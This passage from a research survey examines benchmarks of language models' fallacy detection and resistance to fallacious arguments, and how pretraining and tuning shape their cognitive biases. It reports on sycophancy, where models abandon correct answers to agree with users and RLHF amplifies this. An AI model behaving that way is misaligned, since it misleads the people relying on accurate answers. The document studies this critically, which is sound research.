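The models' F1 scores ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93, while a program that flagged every sentence would score 0.67. A model that catches every fallacy and scores 0.93 also flags about 15% of the sound sentences. At 0.85, it flags about 35% of them.

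Reasoning models generally raised more false alarms. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which do not write out their reasoning by default, did better than the reasoning models DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overanalyze harmless text. Asking a model to look for a fallacy may encourage it to find one, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so.

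When the task was to name the fallacy, reasoning models had some advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1. The scoring also rewards caution. A correct label in position i of a model's list earns 1/i points, and a wrong one costs 1/i. A model that puts the right label first and adds three wrong ones therefore scores

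1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 = −0.08,

which is worse than giving no answer at all. All nine models ended up with negative totals on the Reddit posts. Xu and colleagues attribute Grok-2's second place to its habit of giving few labels, so the ranking partly measures how many labels a model lists.

### Textbook examples and unfamiliar ones

Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz tested whether a theory of argument would help models name fallacies. In Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, they use pragma-dialectics, which defines a fallacy as a violation of one of ten rules for a fair discussion. Attacking an opponent's motives, for example, breaks the "Freedom Rule". They gave three GPT models 86 fallacies, half of them from the literature on the theory and half close variations. They also used examples from LOGIC, a dataset taken mainly from student quiz websites. An answer counted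 as correct only if both the rule and the explanation were right:

| Material and prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook examples, question only | 30% | 49% | 13% |
| Textbook examples, with the ten rules | 12% | 42% | 39% |
| Textbook examples, with one worked example | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| LOGIC, with two worked examples | 23% | 29% | 23% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the worked example broke the same rule as the argument in question, so GPT-4o could have got the rule right by repeating it. The low scores on LOGIC are all the more surprising, since both worked examples there also broke the same rule as the argument. On personal attacks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were correct only 2% of the time. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz point out that the attacks in LOGIC are subtler. In the worked examples, the speakers call people crooks and Nazis, while in one LOGIC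 argument the speaker claims that students who want cell phones in school have no idea what they are talking about.

They also conclude that large language models perform worse than much smaller classifiers trained specifically to label fallacies. But they took this comparison from other papers and did not run the classifiers on their own examples. A classifier trained on thousands of labeled examples from a dataset has learned how that dataset's annotators use the labels, whereas a general model has to infer this from a short prompt.

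Researchers also disagree about what counts as a natural example. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz treat LOGIC as data from "the wild", but Xu and colleagues describe many of its examples as trivial and remote from everyday reasoning.

### Disagreement over labels

Some of the models' apparent mistakes are reasonable answers that the dataset does not accept. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. This could be false causality, if the last victory has no influence on the next, or causal oversimplification, if it helps but other factors matter too.

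Annotators often disagree about such cases. Researchers measure agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. According to Helwe and colleagues, agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 for American political debates and from 0.38 to 0.64 for a set of Reddit comments, depending on the fallacy. It rose to 0.79 when annotators only had to decide whether a comment contained a personal attack. Hong and colleagues reported 0.86 for FALLACIES, where each faulty step illustrates one intended fallacy.

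Most teams settle disagreements by vote or discussion and keep a single label. This lowers the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If a fifth of the texts have two equally good labels and only one counts as correct, even a perfect reader would average about 90%.

MAFALDA accepts several labels instead. It combines earlier datasets and contains 200 annotated texts with 260 fallacies, along with 9,545 texts without annotations. A model has to mark the passage that contains a fallacy and name it. Its answer earns

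C = (|p ∩ g| / h) × [l ∈ L],

where |p ∩ g| is the overlap between the model's passage p and the annotators' passage g, and h is a length that scales the overlap. The last factor is 1 if the model's label l is in the set L of accepted labels and 0 otherwise. In the New Hampshire example, either label would earn full credit. Annotators can also mark a fallacy as optional, so that a model does not lose points for leaving it out.

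This solves the problem of overlapping labels but leaves open what counts as a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail the conclusion. Taken literally, that definition makes almost every appeal to an expert a fallacy, even when the expert is well qualified, because experts can be wrong. Other researchers count such an appeal as sound if the expert is competent in the field. A model that follows one definition will lose points on a benchmark that uses the other.

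### Recognizing a pattern or judging an argument

The most serious criticism of these tests is that a model can do well without judging arguments. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, start from the idea that most fallacies are bad versions of a reasonable pattern. For example, an appeal to authority about the climate is reasonable if it cites a climatologist but not if it cites a talk-show host. To tell the difference, a reader has to check whether the person cited is an expert.

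Testing whether a model can spot fallacies requires good arguments that use the same patterns as the fallacies. Singh and colleagues looked for such arguments in four benchmarks, including MAFALDA. Among 183 texts labeled as free of fallacies, independent annotators found only three such arguments. The rest were mostly stray remarks, bare opinions and arguments of other kinds. A program could therefore score well by flagging every appeal to authority as a fallacy, whether good or bad.

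To test whether programs do this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write good arguments with the same topics and patterns as the fallacies in CoCoLoFa, one of the benchmarks. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 58.9% of these arguments, compared with 16.6% of the benchmark's own fallacy-free texts.

To test whether the classifier was just confused by machine-written text, Singh and colleagues also generated arguments on the same topics with a different pattern. A confused classifier would give both sets the original fallacy's label about equally often. This one gave that label to only 0.4% of the arguments with a different pattern, and it labeled 85.9% of them with the fallacy that matched the pattern they used. It had learned to recognize patterns but not to judge whether an argument used them well.

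This control is imperfect because annotators confirmed only 77.5% of the arguments with a different pattern as sound. But the false alarms on the matched arguments remained when the researchers counted only arguments that annotators had confirmed as sound. Three large language models with no training on the benchmarks also confused patterns with fallacies. The effect was weaker on a set of sound arguments that another team had chosen for their resemblance to fallacies.

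The same weakness affects SmartyPat-Bench, whose sound sentences are ordinary web text and look nothing like the joke questions. A model checking a serious essay may therefore raise more false alarms than it does on the benchmark, because the essay is likely to contain many legitimate appeals to experts, causes and analogies.

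## Whether models keep a correct answer against fallacious arguments

A model that can spot a fallacy in a text may still give in when someone uses the same fallacy to argue with it. Two benchmarks test for this. In LOGICOM, from 2023, one model tries to change another's position on a controversial topic. In LoFa, published in July 2026, models defend factual answers they already get right, so giving in is always a mistake.

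### Debates without a right answer

In LOGICOM, language models play three roles: a persuader argues for a claim, a debater responds, and a moderator checks after each round whether the debater now agrees. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as debaters on 200 claims in July and August 2023, always with GPT-3.5 as the persuader. The claims were two opposing positions on each of 100 topics from a New York Times debate series, for example that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal.

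The persuader argued for each claim in three ways. It wrote ordinary arguments on its own, or a helper model rewrote them to be fair and convincing, or a helper rewrote them to include fallacies. The fair rewriting served to check whether having a helper was enough to make the persuader more convincing. The debater ended up agreeing with this share of the claims:

| Debater | Ordinary arguments | Fair rewriting | Fallacious rewriting |
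|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | about 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 37% | about 40% | 67% |

The figures for fair rewriting are calculated from the share of claims on which only one of the two helpers succeeded. They suggest that the helper alone made little difference.

Payandeh and colleagues report that fallacies succeeded 41% more often than ordinary arguments with GPT-3.5 and 69% more often with GPT-4, but the rates in the table imply increases of 28% and 81%. The count of GPT-4's position changes is also hard to reconcile with the table. GPT-4 disagreed at first in 1,475 of its 1,800 debates and changed its position in about 20% of those. Even if it had agreed in all the other debates, its overall agreement rate would have been only about 35%, below its lowest rate in the table. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fallacious rewriting helped the persuader than of how much it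 helped.

Even accurate rates would not show how many mistakes the debaters made, because nobody can grade an opinion on declawing cats as right or wrong. A debater may have changed its position because of a bad argument, because it held its first opinion weakly, or because there was a good point among the fallacies.

The opposing claims partly solve this problem. If GPT-4 accepted 67% of the 200 claims, it accepted 134 claims on 100 topics, so it must have accepted both sides of at least 34 topics in separate debates. This inconsistency means GPT-4 was wrong in at least one of the two debates on each of those topics, but we can't tell which one.

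GPT-3.5 also fell for fallacies that it had written itself. The appendix to Payandeh and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes a debate about Mother Teresa in which GPT-3.5 played both the persuader and the debater. The persuader told the debater that a machine has little understanding of human suffering, and the debater did not recognize this as a personal attack.

### How LoFa works

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built LoFa (short for "logical fallacy") from 1,952 questions whose answers can be checked on Wikipedia. One asks which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The answer is oxygen. For each question, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote arguments for a wrong answer, in this case silicon, using ten types of fallacy. The test then proceeds as follows:

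1. The model answers the question by choosing from a list of options. If it gets the answer wrong, the test ends.
2. The tester states the false claim without any argument and asks the question again. If the model now gives the wrong answer, the test ends.
3. The tester presents an argument that uses one of the ten fallacies, and the model replies in its own words.
4. The tester repeats the question. If the model still doesn't give the wrong answer, the tester presents another argument with the same type of fallacy, up to a total of three.

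Step 1 excludes questions the model cannot answer. Step 2 excludes cases in which it accepts a false claim just because the user believes it. LFR@k (Logical Fallacy Resistance) is the share of the remaining cases in which the model has not given the wrong answer after k arguments.

If 700 questions are eligible and, after three arguments, the model still has given no wrong answer to 560 of them, then LFR@3 = 560/700 = 80%.

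The options include "don't know", which counts as resistance. If the model answered "don't know" to 60 of the 560 questions, it kept its correct answer in only 500 cases, or 71%. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly denied that people learn faster when lessons match their preferred "learning style". It switched to "don't know" after the first argument and chose a wrong answer after the third, so the case counts as resistance at k = 1 and k = 2 even though the model had already given up its correct answer.

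The screening in step 2 also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose two models each know 900 answers:

| | Gives in to the bare claim | Eligible | Gives in to the arguments | LFR@3 | Never gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 400 | 80 | 80% | 320 |
| Model B | 100 | 800 | 200 | 75% | 600 |

Model A has the higher score, but Model B is much harder to mislead. A high LFR@3 means that arguments rarely change a model's answer when a bare claim has not. Judging how reliable a model is in conversation also requires knowing how often the bare claim changed its answer.

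### Results for six models

Shen and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, two OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3, and averaged the results over three runs. They ran the OpenAI models between May and July 2025. The table shows LFR@3 averaged over four sets of questions. Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were the same, and a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack.

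| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.75% | 26.40% | 43.56% | 58.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.38% | 20.34% | 45.41% | 71.62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.17% | 29.42% | 57.05% | 80.12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.21% | 55.60% | 58.53% | 40.36% |
| GPT-4 | 84.01% | 79.54% | 78.11% | 71.14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.48% | 86.84% | 85.45% | 80.16% |

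Even DeepSeek-V3 switched to a wrong answer in about one in ten cases where it had just answered correctly. It also did worse than GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, scoring 79% to GPT-4's 91%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance to fallacious arguments consistently improves with model size. The Llama averages fit this conclusion, although the smallest model's average should be about 61.8%, because one of the ten scores behind it appears to be a misprint. On equivocation, however, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model, and the 405B model still gave in about 70% of the time.

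A conversation with the 70B model shows how equivocation works. The model first answered correctly that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil was the true host, citing first its football culture, then its players, and finally its broadcasting rights. The model twice replied that "host" normally means the country that stages the tournament. After the third argument, it conceded that Brazil was the host "in a sense", and then chose Brazil when the tester repeated the original question. Following a user's unusual definition can be reasonable in conversation, but the model mistakenly kept using it to answer a question that used "host" in its ordinary sense.

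All three Llama models were weakest against equivocation, followed by straw men, while both OpenAI models had their lowest averages on appeals to authority. Shen and colleagues call such a pattern an architectural fingerprint, but models from one family usually share training data and methods as well as an architecture, so any of these could explain it.

### Which kinds of fallacy work best

Shen and colleagues divide the ten fallacies into those that distract from the issue or distort it and those that rely on poor reasoning or evidence. They report that models resist the second group better than the first.

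However, they group two of the fallacies inconsistently. When they introduce the groups, they count false cause as distraction and appeal to authority as poor reasoning. In the results, they do the reverse. The choice matters for the two strongest models:

| Model | Advantage on poor reasoning, as grouped in the results | As grouped in the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.1 points | 13.7 points |
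| GPT-4 | 6.2 points | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3 points | −0.7 points |

The difference is therefore robust only for Llama 3.1 405B, where equivocation and straw men account for it. The model resisted the other distractions well, including about 90% of personal attacks and 89% of red herrings, which change the subject. The results support conclusions about particular fallacies better than a general rule about distraction.

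### GPT-4 and appeals to authority

GPT-4's LFR@3 against appeals to authority is 39.2% on one of the four sets of questions and between 71% and 79% on the other three. The published average is 71.14%, which may be a copying error because it is identical to GPT-4's score on one of the sets. The four scores average 66.9%. Appeals to authority are GPT-4's weakest point by either average, but 39.2% greatly exaggerates the weakness.

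The score also depends on which model writes the arguments. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1. On the same questions, GPT-4's resistance to appeals to authority rose from 39.2% to 74.5%. The type of fallacy was the same, so the 35-point difference must come mainly from what the arguments said and how well they were written.

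On that set, changing the writer raised average resistance by 12 points for GPT-4 and by about 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 remained the most resistant of the three, so its lead there was not simply due to familiarity with another DeepSeek model's style.

### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After any layer, researchers can calculate which token would be the most likely output if processing stopped there. Shen and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B in two cases where a fallacious argument swayed it.

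In both cases, the highest-ranked tokens in layers 0 to 19 were unrelated to the answer. From about layer 20 to layer 25, they were words such as "None" or "neither". After that, the wrong answer ranked highest. Shen and colleagues call the middle stage a "cognitive void" and interpret it as uncertainty about how to reconcile the argument with the model's existing knowledge.

In another case, the model kept the correct answer. The question was who discovered that light is an electromagnetic wave, which was James Clerk Maxwell. Without an argument, "James" emerged at layer 23. With a fallacious argument, "none" appeared in layers 20 to 26, but with a lower probability than in the two failures, and "James" returned at layer 29.

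The interpretation is plausible, but it is based on three cases from one small model. The analysis shows when the answer changes but not why. To test whether the middle layers cause the failure, researchers would have to alter the model's internal state there and see whether the final answer changes. They would also need to compare fallacious arguments with other misleading text, since any conflict between a prompt and a model's knowledge might produce the same pattern.

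### Step-by-step prompting

Shen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would resist better if they told it to think step by step. They used the set of questions on which it had done worst:

| Fallacy | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 70.0% | 88.6% |
| Straw man | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| False dilemma | 70.2% | 82.5% |
| Red herring | 85.1% | 96.9% |
| Slippery slope | 81.2% | 92.7% |
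| False cause | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| Circular reasoning | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| Hasty generalization | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Equivocation | 65.3% | 72.2% |
| Appeal to authority | 39.2% | 37.3% |

The prompt helped against nine of the ten fallacies. The largest gain was 18.6 points, against personal attacks, although the paper's text gives the largest as 13.16 points, against straw men.

The exception was the appeal to authority, where GPT-4 dropped 1.9 points with step-by-step prompting. Shen and colleagues suggest that this prompting may make GPT-4 more deferential to authorities, but such a small drop on fewer than 500 questions could easily be chance. A simpler explanation for the lack of improvement is that GPT-4 cannot tell whether a study exists by reasoning carefully. It could reason well about a quotation from a Nobel laureate and still be misled if it believed the quotation was genuine.

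The experiment is also a weak test of step-by-step reasoning, because the repeated question still included an instruction to choose an option without explanation. If GPT-4 followed that instruction, it could write out its reasoning when replying to the arguments but not when choosing its final answer.

### Faulty reasoning or invented evidence?

Shen and colleagues attribute the changed answers to the fallacies because the models had already rejected the same claims when given no argument. But the arguments added false evidence as well as fallacies. Before writing them, DeepSeek-R1 invented a finding to support each wrong answer, with made-up studies and precise statistics. The instructions for writing the arguments included this material along with true facts.

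The invented finding for the question about the Earth's crust is that silicon makes up 55.4% of its mass. If that were true, silicon would be the most abundant element, so a model that accepts the figure and answers "silicon" has reasoned correctly from a false premise.

Every argument for a false answer must contain a false premise or a faulty step, and many of the LoFa arguments contain both. To separate their effects, researchers would need two more versions of each argument:

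- **Invented facts without a fallacy.** The false finding would lead to the wrong answer by a valid argument of about the same length.
- **A fallacy without invented facts.** All the premises would be true, but the wrong answer would not follow from them.

Neither the main experiment nor the appendices include such controls. Suppose a model had an LFR@3 of 77% against the full arguments. If its LFR@3 against the invented facts alone were 80%, the fallacies would lower the score by only 3 points. If it were 95%, they would lower it by 18.

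LOGICOM compares fallacious arguments with reasonable ones, but it does not keep the facts the same in both. The instructions to its fallacious helper listed "false information" as one of the fallacies to use. A debater could therefore lose to a well-structured argument built on a false statement, and the result would count as susceptibility to fallacies.

Some of the LoFa results still suggest that the form of an argument matters. The writing instructions supplied invented findings for all ten fallacies, yet Llama 3.1 405B resisted 93% of circular arguments and only 29% of equivocations. The published equivocations rely mostly on changing the meaning of a word, and some contain no invented statistics. Llama's weakness against equivocation is therefore the study's best evidence that a fallacy itself can mislead a model.

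Appeals to authority provide the weakest evidence on this question, because the published examples depend on invented experts, institutions and endorsements. Citing a competent geologist about the Earth's crust is normally good reasoning, so the main fault in these arguments is that the expert is invented. Sound and fallacious appeals are also hard to tell apart in tests of fallacy recognition, where programs often mistake legitimate appeals to experts for fallacies.

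Even so, a model that abandons a well-known fact because of an unverified quotation has made a mistake. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the answer being oxygen, then reads a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the answer is silicon. The odds for oxygen should fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, which is still a probability of about 91%. Switching to silicon would be reasonable only if the report were much stronger evidence. The model's mistake is giving the source too much weight, and training it only to recognize fallacies might not correct this.

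The arguments may also be easier to resist than a skilled human's. One of the circular arguments contains a description of its own logic as circular, and an equivocation about the World Cup is labeled an equivocation in its own text. DeepSeek-R1 also checked whether each argument contained the intended fallacy. Its judgments matched a five-person panel's more than 95% of the time, but an argument can fit the definition of a fallacy and still be unconvincing.

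Shen and colleagues also tested whether models that resist bad arguments write better ones. They asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to argue for debatable opinions and for false answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the logic. Gemini rated 94% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments for the opinions as sound, compared with 92% of GPT-4's. For the false answers, the figures were 25% and 9%. Shen and colleagues describe a clear positive correlation between argument quality and resistance, but two models are too few to establish one.

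### Ordinary wrong reasoning and newer models

The models tested in LoFa were already old when the paper appeared. The newest, DeepSeek-V3, dates from December 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. A related experiment tested some slightly newer models, but not with deliberately fallacious arguments.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday knowledge. They then challenged each model's answer with a different answer from another model. When the first answer was right, the challenge was a sincere attempt at the question that had gone wrong. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in the challenge:

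| Challenge | Average of eight models | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with full reasoning | 45.2% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| Wrong answer with about half the reasoning | 34.3% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| Wrong answer alone | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 33.6% |
| "The answer should be" followed by the wrong answer | 75.7% | 46.6% | 69.5% | 86.6% |

On average, adding full reasoning to a wrong answer made it almost three times as persuasive. This suggests that much of the effect in LoFa does not depend on deliberate fallacies, since ordinary mistaken reasoning can also lead models to abandon correct answers.

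The flat assertion worked best, even though it gave no reasoning. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this, since the other three challenges in the table asked the model to weigh the new information against its earlier analysis, while the flat assertion could pass for an instruction to change the answer. Still, the result shows why the screening in LoFa matters. Without it, a test would count many cases of simple deference to the user as failures of logic.

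Models also abandoned a correct answer less often when they judged both answers side by side (31% on average) than when the wrong one came as a challenge with full reasoning (45%). The competing answers were the same in both setups, so faulty reasoning alone cannot explain the difference.

These percentages are not comparable with LFR@3 because Kim and Khashabi challenged each answer only once and selected questions on which models disagreed, which were probably harder than average. Their results show that GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, both from 2025, could still be persuaded to abandon correct answers, but not whether they would resist the LoFa arguments better than the older models did.

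## How training and architecture produce these biases

Song and colleagues trace cognitive biases in language models to three causes: human errors in the pretraining text, features of the network, and later tuning toward what human raters prefer. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation by changing something and measuring the result. The rest is inference:

| Proposed cause | What experimenters have changed | What they infer |
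|---|---|---|
| Human errors in the text | The whole pretrained model, with the tuning data held constant | That the text is responsible, and not another difference between the models |
| Features of the network | Depth, masking and position signals in small networks | That the same mechanism explains order effects in large models |
| Tuning toward human preferences | The tuning data, and the attention patterns of successive versions | That raters' own biases carry over to the model |

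### Base models and tuned models

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) compared belief bias, the decoy effect and the certainty effect in pretrained ("base") models and their tuned successors.

The decoy effect is a shift toward an option when an inferior version of it is added. In one question, a phone with a quality rating of 40 costs $130 and a phone rated 60 costs $350. The treatment prompt adds another phone rated 60 for $438. Nobody should buy it, because the $350 phone has the same rating, but adding the $438 phone leads some people to switch from the $130 phone to the $350 one.

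The certainty effect is the extra attraction of an outcome that is guaranteed. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the $4,000 gamble. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain, they tend to take the $3,000. Yet the second question only multiplies both probabilities by four. If u is the utility of each prize and u(0) = 0, then

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000) exactly when 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

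Either choice is reasonable on its own, but switching between the two questions breaks expected utility theory.

The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which a model picks the target option, minus the same share for control prompts. In the belief-bias tests, the target is the correct answer, and the score measures how much a helpful real-world belief improves accuracy compared with nonsense words. The table shows each base model's score followed by its tuned successor's:

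| Bias | GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B → Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper target | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, more expensive target | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

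The certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families, though the rise in T5's certainty score was not significant. The decoy results are mixed. An intermediate OpenAI model with instruction tuning but no RLHF scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, which suggests that RLHF raised the score further, but OpenAI has not published enough about these models to rule out other differences.

A base model's score near zero is also hard to interpret. A model that labels every argument valid scores zero for belief bias because its answers don't depend on content or logic. In the GPT family, belief-bias scores rose together with accuracy, so part of the increase may come from models that had begun to do the task. When the prompt included a few unrelated sample questions to show the format, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score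 without samples. The other base models' scores stayed low.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did not continue the trend uniformly. With one sample question in the prompt, it scored lower than text-davinci-003 on the certainty effect (0.20 versus 0.43) but higher on the decoy effect with a more expensive target (0.38 versus 0.00).

### Exchanging the tuning data

Two finished models usually differ in pretraining text, architecture, size and tuning data, so a difference in their biases could come from any of these. Comparing a base model with its tuned version isolates the effect of tuning, but doesn't show whether the tuning data created the bias or brought out a tendency the base model already had.

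In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) exchanged the tuning data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. They tested the 12 models for 32 biases, including the 30 from Malberg and colleagues.

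If the tuning data determine a bias, models tuned on the same data should score alike. If the base model determines it, models with the same base should. The table gives the average score over three seeds for four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
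| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing, hindsight and belief bias vary with the base model. Loss aversion is an exception, because it varies with the tuning data. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored above zero, while the highest score among the six tuned on Flan was 0.01. Among 32 biases, one such exception could be due to chance.

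To compare models on all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between the points. Models with different bases were on average 12% farther apart than models with the same base. Models tuned on different data were only 4% farther apart than models tuned on the same data. The base model therefore matters more than the tuning data, but even models that share a base differ a great deal.

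Some of that variation is random. Three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, identical except for the random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status-quo bias. Without repeating the training with different seeds, a researcher could easily have attributed such a difference to the data.

This design supports a causal claim because the experimenters changed one factor while holding the other constant, and measured how much scores vary by chance. But they swapped the entire base model, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text. The same pattern appeared in six publicly available versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike in design, with gaps of 11% for the base model and 1% for the tuning data.

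Song and colleagues cite this study for the claim that models inherit biases from human errors in their training text. But the researchers who ran it did not vary or examine that text, and they considered pretraining the same model on different texts too expensive. The claim is plausible but remains an inference.

The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible if pretraining leaves tendencies that become visible once tuning has taught a model to answer questions. In that case, tuning can raise the scores while the base model largely determines which biases appear. The scores do not always rise, though. OLMo's original tuning moved its belief-bias score from 0.04 to −0.32 on valid arguments and from 0.00 to 0.53 on invalid ones. A model would produce this pattern if it answered "invalid" more often when an argument mentioned real things.

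### Dormant heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for such hidden tendencies inside models. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a cue made a model abandon a correct answer. A cue might be a user's remark that the answer is B, or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. They then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

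In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, a few attention heads caused most of the switches. Resetting eight of these heads to the output they gave without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a tuned model barely changed its behavior, so tuning had not built the tendency into those weights.

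Most base models already followed cues in plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon in favor of a cue. Gupta and colleagues tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the tuned model followed cues at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Tuning can therefore bring out a bias even when the tuning data contain no example of it.

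The format also affects whether tuning appears harmful. When the tuned and untuned versions were both given plain text, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of six model families and raised it only in OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%.

### Tuning toward human preferences

The best-studied bias linked to RLHF is sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

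Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how training can magnify such a preference. In the idealized form of RLHF they study, the new probability of a response y is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than disagreeing. With β = 0.5, agreement rises to 73%, and with β = 0.25 to 88%. A modest preference among raters can thus become a strong habit. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and it concerns sycophancy, so it does not show that raters cause anchoring or framing effects.

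When a model's intermediate versions are public, researchers can see at what point in training a tendency appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a preference for harmless options jumped in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. No such jump appeared in the reasoning model OLMo 3 32B Think, which also went through DPO, but with pairs that ranked the quality of reasoning. This preference is not an error, but the contrast suggests that a tendency depends more on what the pairs reward than on the use of DPO itself.

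Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed OLMo 3 7B through its training with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted how often a single answer made up more than 65% of the responses:

| Stage | One dominant answer |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 17.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 35.8% |
| DPO | 46.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% |

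Dominant answers that persisted when requests were set in everyday scenarios rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. Most of the growth depended on how the request was worded. These fixed preferences are not cognitive biases in the usual sense, but they fit the view that pretraining sets a model's stable tendencies and tuning changes how they appear.

Human raters cannot fully explain these biases. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 tests during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved each version's response to a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The training recipe also matters. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was less susceptible to cues than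 Tulu 3, which starts from the same base model.

### Causal masking and order effects

Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This alone can favor early information, because later tokens incorporate it and pass it on.

Take three tokens, and suppose each one draws equally on every token it can see. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. In the next layer it again draws equally on all three, but by then the second token is already half made of the first. The table shows how much each original token contributes to the third position. The right-hand column adds a residual connection, which carries a token's own content forward from layer to layer, here with half the weight:

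| Layers | Masking alone (tokens 1, 2, 3) | With a residual connection (tokens 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

In this calculation, which uses no text, masking alone makes the first token dominate. Adding the residual connection leaves the middle token with the least influence.

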